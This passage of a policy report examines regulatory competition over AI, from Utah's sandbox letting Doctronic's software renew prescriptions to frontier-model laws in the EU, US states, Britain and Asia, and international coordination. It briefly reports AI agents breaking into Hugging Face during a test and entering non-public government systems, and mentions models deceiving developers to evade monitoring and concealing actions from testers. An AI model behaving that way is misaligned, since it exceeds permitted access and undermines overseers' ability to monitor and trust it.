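The software declined 28% of renewal requests, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of those cases, or about 9% of all requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the results collected so far will come from a more cautious version than the one making decisions. The AI Airlock had the same difficulty with updates to medical software.

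After about three months, the Office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its software and the doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most benefits later.

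After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal before the pharmacy received it. The software had therefore been used only as an assistant, so its record cannot show how many mistakes would reach patients once doctors checked renewals only afterwards.

Faster prescription renewal could help patients, who may become ill if they run out of tablets while waiting for a signature. Doctronic's proposal cites shortages of primary care doctors in all but five of Utah's counties. The company's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. Those difficulties include cost, which faster renewal does not solve, so the pilot can affect only part of that 30%.

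### Doctors' objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which oversees doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board objected to this and called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and did not suspend the pilot. Officials said they had thoroughly vetted the company's safety plan.

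However, the vetting had missed problems with two drugs, which the Office later removed from the approved list. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the list at 192 drugs. One of the two was butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills that can cause dependence, although Doctronic had promised to concentrate on drugs with little potential for abuse. The other was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can trigger dangerous ones in some patients with heart disease. Doctors on the licensing board might have noticed both problems before the launch.

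Doctors' groups outside Utah had wider concerns. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the American Medical Association believes the software lacks the full clinical context and the accountability to decide alone. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, asked the Utah board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards like those for human doctors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

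The dispute is partly about what to compare the software with. It lacks some of the information in a patient's medical record, but a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without looking at much of the record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, examined whether to make access to the patient's existing record a condition of the pilot, and compared the software's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew. That comparison is fair for the average renewal, but it is less reassuring for the rare patient whose record contains a fact that makes the drug dangerous.

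In response to the board's protest, the Office set up a working group with the board, tightened its requirements on health records and clarified who is liable. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators. The board obtained stricter conditions from a state that had already approved the product, much as Germany and France did with Tesla.

### Federal regulators stand aside

A state sandbox can waive only state rules. The states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. Doctronic and Utah treat renewing a prescription as the practice of medicine. Researchers at Penn LDI, a health policy institute, argue that Doctronic's software meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted in the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, concluded that the software should probably count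 as a device.

The FDA has not acted on the pilot. In January it said the matter fell outside its remit (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*), and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission (Tribune Chronicle, *Is AI the right prescription*, 2026). Under the agreement, the company is responsible for obtaining any federal permission, so Utah has not vouched for the pilot's legality under federal law.

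The FDA's position could still change. Lowell Schiller, its former chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has over medical marijuana, or later require the company to comply. A bill in Congress would settle the question by amending federal law to let AI systems prescribe. For now, no national standard limits competition between the states.

### Whether other states followed

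Doctronic chose Utah partly because of its rules. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and welcomed technology. The choice is regulatory arbitrage, although Doctronic did not have to move its staff and its chatbot was already available across the country.

Other companies have since applied. Legion Health got approval in April 2026 to renew psychiatric medicines for stable patients, under tighter limits than Doctronic's, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. By October, Utah had also approved August AI for renewals and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, though neither had started. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. Reviewing each one carefully, as the state's small office has promised, would be a heavy load, and a backlog could tempt it to be less thorough.

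There is less evidence that other states are copying Utah. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Pavelle said that Texas and Wyoming had similar programmes for relaxing rules. Texas passed its AI sandbox law in June 2025, months before Utah signed with Doctronic, so it cannot have been reacting to this pilot. Several states are making room for AI in healthcare, but the clearest imitation is within Utah, where the second and third companies obtained terms modelled on the first company's.

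Utah's officials have not justified the pilot by pointing to a rival state either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* mentioned better care, lower costs and the "certainty" that companies need. The agreement covers only Utah residents, so nearly all the harm from a bad decision would fall on Utah. As in Arizona, that did not guarantee caution at the start, but it may explain why officials responded when local doctors complained.

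Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in less than a year. Nolla's software may diagnose mild or moderate acne in adults and choose among approved creams and gels. It must turn away pregnant women and people with severe acne. These limits are sensible, and prescribing the wrong acne cream is usually less serious than prescribing the wrong heart drug. But Utah signed the agreement with Nolla before Doctronic's pilot had produced evidence about unsupervised decisions. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's software also needed the FDA's permission.

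### Proposals to waive more rules

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test AI products with some rules temporarily relaxed. It named healthcare, transport and professional services among the possible areas and asked for evidence until January 2026. The Lab remains a proposal. Ministers said they would not relax protections for safety, consumers, workers or fundamental rights, so the Lab's scope would depend heavily on which rules they counted as protections. The British requirement that a human sign off every X-ray report would be hard to classify, because a hospital that wants to use ChestLink might see it as an outdated formality, while a radiologist might see it as a safety rule.

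The American proposal goes further. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal rules. Companies could renew these two-year waivers for up to ten years in all. The agency responsible for a rule would have a deadline to object, and the White House would treat silence as agreement. This would reverse the usual burden, and a safety rule could be waived because an overworked agency failed to answer in time. Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, a company like Doctronic could ask for relief from the federal device rules that Utah has no power to waive.

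## Laws on frontier AI models in the EU, the United States and Britain

Utah had to suspend a licensing law before Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions. Developers of frontier AI rarely need a similar exemption, because no law in the EU, the United States or Britain requires them to get permission before releasing a model. These governments therefore can't race to approve frontier models first. Any competition between them is over what developers must disclose, how quickly they must report accidents, whether outsiders audit them and how much they are fined for breaking the rules.

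### Release without a licence

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2025 developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without waiting for a reply. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

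American states require less. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, their laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before or at the release of each new model. No official has to approve either document. A federal executive order of June 2026 invites certain developers to voluntarily share models with the government before release, so that it can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity.

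Congress has considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop the release of certain models, though its decisions could be challenged in court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

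The same day, President Trump and the heads or founders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says codifying these steps in law may make sense over time, but a company that ignores it currently faces no penalty.

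Britain also relies on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models, often before release, because developers agree to give it access.

China is the main exception. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this amounts to an authorisation requirement for most chatbots. But the assessments mostly concern banned content, especially political content, and barely cover the dangers that Western laws on frontier AI address, such as help with making biological weapons. Services offered only abroad are exempt.

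A licence to release a model might also fail to prevent accidents during testing. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. In November the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that it was suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

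### The EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI

In 2026 the EU delayed large parts of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the delayed duties would have applied. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), since updated, gives the new dates.

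| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reasons for the postponement are administrative. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and certification systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first of the standards only in October 2026. Without the postponement, companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had yet translated into engineering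 terms.

Politicians were also concerned about competitiveness. In July 2025 more than forty chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) notes that the language around the reform included "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

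The form of the delay suggests that companies' wishes mattered as well as the missing standards. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in force. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law replaced this mechanism with fixed delays, so the duties will wait even if the standards arrive early. But the standards are so late that the difference may be small.

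The Omnibus changed some rules as well as their dates. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it added two prohibitions, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes sexual images of children. It also weakened a duty already in force, although the guide states that it rolled back nothing of the kind. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk, and made it depend on the purpose the provider states.

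This has little effect on frontier AI. Sarah Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, confirms that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The EU gave way on the part of the Act that burdens thousands of ordinary European companies and kept the part that mostly burdens a few large American developers. A government racing to attract frontier developers would have relaxed the rules for general-purpose models instead.

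### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers repeated the commitment that July, but Parliament has not passed a bill. In February 2025 The Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and were worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

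If those sources were right, this is better evidence of a race to the bottom than anything in British medical device policy, because the manifesto gives a rough idea of what the government would have done alone. The idea is only rough because parties in opposition promise things that look harder in office. Ministers may also have been trying to avoid a trade quarrel with Washington, which is a different motive from attracting firms.

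Any harm from the delay is hard to see so far, because the large developers have mostly let the AI Security Institute test their models anyway. The Institute would be in a weak position if one of them refused.

### Washington tries to override the states

The American federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without first passing one of its own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, arguing in part that a patchwork of rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states.

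Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then tried to combine pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) with federal duties. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also have required large developers to hire a licensed outside auditor within a year and every six months after that, more often than any state requires.

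The Future of Privacy Forum lists ways in which the draft was weaker than state law. The draft capped a developer's fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, and its definition of a reportable incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. But the definition was broader in one respect, because it did not require anyone to have been harmed. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the bill should not pass as written, but that a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

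In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says that pre-emption now covers only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and leaves states free to legislate on matters such as privacy and child safety. That reassured consumer groups but does little to protect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they deal with catastrophic risk. In exchange for pre-emption, the office says, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities if catastrophic risk is imminent.

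These attempts would affect the strictness of AI rules in different ways. The 2025 ban would have removed state rules and put nothing in their place. The FRONTIER Act would replace three state laws with nationwide duties, including in states that have no such law. It would also end competition between states over these rules, whether that competition was making them stricter or looser. Congress has passed neither measure.

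### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI warned that the bill would push engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that does not require audits.

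New York followed a similar path more quickly. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to replace most of the text with language close to California's. The agreement removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states.

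Illinois then adopted a requirement that California had dropped, annual independent audits of large frontier developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require them.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
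| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $3 million for repeat violations |

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put the main duties on large developers. California and New York define these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, for example by training it on a stronger model's outputs, could fall below either threshold.

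These states are responding to one another, and the later laws are slightly stricter than the first, with deadlines cut from 15 days to 72 hours and audits added. But each state stayed close to the existing model, and New York's governor cut a much stricter bill down to fit it. This resembles the race to the middle in American company law more than a race to the top. Companies want one set of rules, which discourages states from being either much tougher or laxer than the others.

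The fines are small for companies of this size. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A state's power to sue may matter more than its fines, and California's case against OpenAI could show this.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act's duties for the riskiest models are vague, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that spells them out. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each new model, and generally have independent evaluators test the model. They also promise to report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

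OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It remained subject to the Act and continued to do business in Europe.

Signing the code brings fairly modest legal benefits. The Commission treats the code as a way to show compliance, but European Parliament Research points out that only official standards create a legal presumption of conformity, and that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Several developers therefore accepted detailed duties without getting full legal protection.

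It is uncertain how much this raised standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them. The code probably did more to stop developers from abandoning existing practices than to create new ones. That would still be valuable if competition were pushing the companies to weaken their safety practices.

The EU code also had some influence in the United States. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI wanted fewer separate regimes and was willing to use a European rule as the common standard. This is close to the mechanism behind the Brussels effect, although California wrote its own requirements.

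### South Korea and Japan

Two Asian governments quickly passed lenient AI laws. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The government promoted it as the world's first comprehensive AI law to be fully in force, since the EU had adopted its Act earlier but was phasing it in. The Korean law requires human oversight of "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, labels on AI-generated content, and risk management for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

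Japan's AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. It imposes no fines. The government can investigate a harmful use of AI, give the company guidance and publish its name, and companies have a general duty to cooperate. Japanese ministers say they want Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. They are openly trying to attract AI companies, much as Arizona's governor did when he welcomed Uber.

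Being first is therefore a poor guide to strictness. South Korea acted hastily but did impose binding duties, which it could tighten later by raising the fines. Some Korean start-ups complained that even these duties came too soon, and asked why their country should regulate before its larger competitors did.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that this kind of reasoning has taken over AI policy. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that moving a few months faster does more for national security than any amount of risk reduction through oversight. He accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in a race, and asks whether deregulation would help either of them win.

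He thinks the case for deregulating to gain a lead depends on three assumptions. The faster country must keep its lead long enough to use it, regulation must slow developers substantially, and the lead must make the country safer on balance. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules reduce the uncertainty that deters investment. Against the third, he argues that unregulated AI endangers the leading country too, so each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them more vulnerable. He worries about cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then about help with biological weapons, and in the long run about AI systems that nobody can control.

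The conclusion has the same structure as the worked example at the start of this report, in which both countries relax their rules and both lose. The second step is the weakest. Most of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and one of the reviews in his notes found that these generally have small effects on competitiveness. That supports the claim that regulation does little damage, but not the stronger claim that it often speeds up innovation. Tesla and BYD are also awkward examples, because both received large subsidies. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI and attracts far more private AI investment than Europe. But much of that money goes to California, which has regulated more than most states, so rules are probably not the main influence on where it goes.

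The first step also weakens the case for strict national rules, because if capabilities spread within months, one country's restraint won't keep dangerous models away from its citizens for long. Strict rules still reduce accidents at home and give other governments something to copy. But Abiri's own evidence implies that the larger dangers require agreement between countries, which strict national laws can't produce by themselves.

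ITIF, a think tank that counts technology companies among its funders, makes nearly the opposite case in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*. It argues that American allies' digital rules are weakening American firms while Chinese firms bear no comparable burden. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant online platforms. American companies have paid 83% of the fines under the EU's data protection law but supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information technology services. ITIF also cites a RAND study that found Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

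These figures measure real costs, but they don't show that those costs help China. Meta's hours equal 355 full-time engineers, about half a per cent of its workforce at the time. The import share probably understates how much business American firms do in Europe, since many serve it from Irish subsidiaries. Chinese models gained most in developing countries, where EU law doesn't apply, and the more likely reasons are that they were cheap and free to download. Chinese developers also face the registration system at home and must comply with the AI Act when they sell in Europe.

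ITIF's evidence mainly concerns competition and data protection law. ITIF mentions the AI Act only as a future burden, fully enforceable from August 2026, and the Omnibus has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The laws on frontier AI are likely to cost much less, because only a few very large companies have to comply and most of them already did much of what the laws require.

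### Whether developers left or held products back

Abiri's vicious circle and ITIF's warning both depend on companies reacting strongly to rules. Companies have said they would. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened several European offices.

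OpenAI came closer to leaving California, though not because of a safety law. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed moving out of the state if the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blocked their plan to restructure the company, which a non-profit controlled. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. In October Bonta accepted the restructuring with conditions, including that OpenAI stay in California. The threat may have helped OpenAI get the terms it wanted, but Bonta was still free to sue it a year later.

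No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or research because of SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or the AI Act. The laws give them little reason to. The AI Act applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and the RAISE Act covers models that operate in New York, so a developer that moved would still have to comply unless it gave up its customers in those places. It would also leave behind many of the engineers it competes to hire.

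Holding back a product is cheaper than moving, and companies have done it repeatedly in Europe.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, four months after the United States and Britain | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences from 2024 excluded developers based in the EU | Data protection |
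| Apple's AI features | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025, months after American ones | Digital Markets Act |

ITIF also cites Microsoft's AI assistant, which arrived late in Europe because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. In these cases European users lost mostly a few months' access, though OpenAI gave Italians clearer information about their data and a way to object to its use before ChatGPT returned. None of the companies blamed the AI Act's duties for frontier models, which were not yet in force for most of the period. OpenEvidence did cite the AI Act when it left Europe, but it makes a medical search tool and is not a frontier developer.

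This may change. Audits in Illinois begin in 2028, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. If a developer withheld a model from Illinois or the EU and gave those duties as its reason, the case for downward pressure would become much stronger.

For now, companies have found it more worthwhile to change rules than to move away from them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Such lobbying can lower standards even in a state that no company intends to leave.

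## What the cases mean for international coordination on frontier AI

Frontier developers have so far fought strict rules at home instead of moving to escape them. But the harm their models cause can cross borders even if the companies stay put, so a government may tolerate dangers that fall mostly on foreigners. The worked example at the start of the report gives the condition for this. A country gains by relaxing its rules if

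*g* > *sH* + *m*

Here *g* is what the country gains in firms, *H* is the total harm its lax rules cause, *s* is the share of that harm that falls at home, and *m* is what the country loses if stricter markets shut out its products.

### Who bears the harm

For a driverless taxi *s* is close to 1, but a frontier model can harm people anywhere, because a criminal in one country can use it to attack a hospital's computers in another. AI agents can also break into computers without their developer intending it, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service.

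Nobody has measured *s* for a frontier model. As a rough guide, we can assume that harm spreads across countries in proportion to the size of their economies, and keep the invented values *g* = 3 and *H* = 12 from the worked example.

| Country | Share of world output | Harm at home (*sH*) | Exclusion cost (*m*) needed to keep it strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 25% | 3 | None |
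| China | About 17% | 2 | 1 |
| Britain | About 3% | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Real harm would not be exactly proportional to economic output, but a large economy has more to lose at home from its own developers' mistakes than a small one. The leading frontier developers are in the two largest economies. The small countries most tempted to regulate loosely have few frontier developers.

### Where the comparison weakens

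Frontier AI has only a few developers, and because they would find it hard to move, *g* in the original sense is small.

The American government is more concerned about its lead over China than about companies leaving. A rule could reduce that lead by slowing American companies down, even if none of them left. A country that relaxes its rules for this reason is not trying to attract companies, so the usual remedies for regulatory arbitrage may not help.

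The worked example also assumed two equal countries, each with firms and victims. For frontier AI, most countries have victims but no leading developer. Their domestic regulations cannot change how a developer trains or tests its models, and they can influence the American and Chinese governments mainly through *m*.

Uncertainty about *H* is probably the largest difference. Road deaths can be counted, but the worst harms from frontier AI have not happened. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over five years. If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They also thought much less severe outcomes were likely. These figures summarise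 opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

This spread matters for the condition. Suppose lax rules have a 10% chance of causing harm of 100 and a 90% chance of causing harm of 2. The expected harm is 11.8, close to the 12 above. A government that counts only the harm it has already seen will use 2 instead. With a home share of 0.25, it weighs a gain of 3 against harm at home of 0.5, and relaxes its rules. The UN's scientific panel on AI described this difficulty in its first report, warning that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

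### What governments have set up so far

Britain founded the first government institute for testing frontier models in November 2023, and other countries followed. A network of such bodies now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on how to evaluate models. The network has also changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is accurate, because members can compare methods and agree on good practice, but the network cannot demand a model, block a release or punish anyone.

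Some members, such as the EU, have legal powers over developers in their own territory, but Britain's institute has none. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but warn that its voluntary access to models has been under threat. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute that will work with other countries towards common standards. As of September, its government had not decided what would happen if the institute's researchers discovered a serious risk, according to Wählisch (2026) in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.

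A series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, and India hosted the next meeting in February 2026. Leaders can make public promises at a summit, but summits have no staff to check whether those promises are kept.

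The most lasting product of the summit series may be the expert report on AI risks that countries agreed to support at Bletchley. Bengio and 95 other experts published it as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) before the Paris summit. Thirty governments, again including those of China and the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report recommends no policies, and the experts acknowledged that they still disagreed on major questions. A shared estimate of *H* would still help, because governments that disagree about the harm will also disagree about the rules meant to prevent it.

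The UN has since created a permanent body for this work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members over American opposition, and Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it. The panel publishes annual reports and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, appeared within about two months. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, since a local failure could spread across borders.

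The UN's AI panel does not cover military AI and cannot prescribe policy. UN officials cannot change its findings, which protects its independence, but governments are free to ignore them. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies weaken when they lose the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

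The panel's reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments, companies, academics and campaigners meet. It first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The forum gives countries that are harmed by AI without hosting developers a say, but it can only discuss. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported in September that China wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance and is also willing to keep talking to the United States directly.

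### The dialogue between the United States and China

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

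The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a fuller agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes notes that China did not mention pre-release tests in its public summary. By 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the warning channel or what counted as an incident, and they had not announced a separate date for the talks due that month.

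After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out that neither side has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Dutch approval of Tesla's system and the Tempe crash show that a human can be formally in charge and still not be paying attention.

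### Mutual recognition above a common minimum

Governments could agree on a minimum standard for frontier models and then accept one another's checks. European medicines agencies did this with drugs, and the UN's vehicle forum does it with car parts. This would appeal to developers because they would need only one set of tests and reports. OpenAI asked California for something similar when it proposed that signing the EU's code should count as compliance.

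No Western government authorises models, so there is no approval for others to recognise yet. Governments could instead recognise safety frameworks, audit reports and test results. The tests would have to give similar results whoever ran them. That is hard because a model's score depends on the tools it has and how long testers let it work, and an agent may conceal what it is doing. The network's guidance is a start, but agreeing on which results are too dangerous is harder than agreeing on how to run the tests.

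The country most likely to defect is a small one that offers quick, undemanding reviews, because mutual recognition would lower both *s* and *m* for it. The EU's reforms of device certification suggest some defences. Inspectors from several countries could assess each reviewer, and regulators could require developers to disclose earlier refusals. Countries whose people are at risk would also need a right to object, and would have to use it.

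### Reliance on a trusted regulator

A country can use another's review without a treaty, as Britain does with European and American approvals of medical devices. Most countries could not recruit enough specialists to test frontier models themselves, so some reliance on other countries' reviews is almost inevitable.

Only the trusted institute would need access to the model, which reduces the risk of leaks. But other governments would need more than a one-line verdict, and a full report might contain trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. The institute would also need a legal right to see the model. If a developer stopped cooperating with Britain's institute, every country relying on that institute would lose the evidence too. Relying on another country's regulator also adds little if that regulator relies on the company, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent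 AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they choose.

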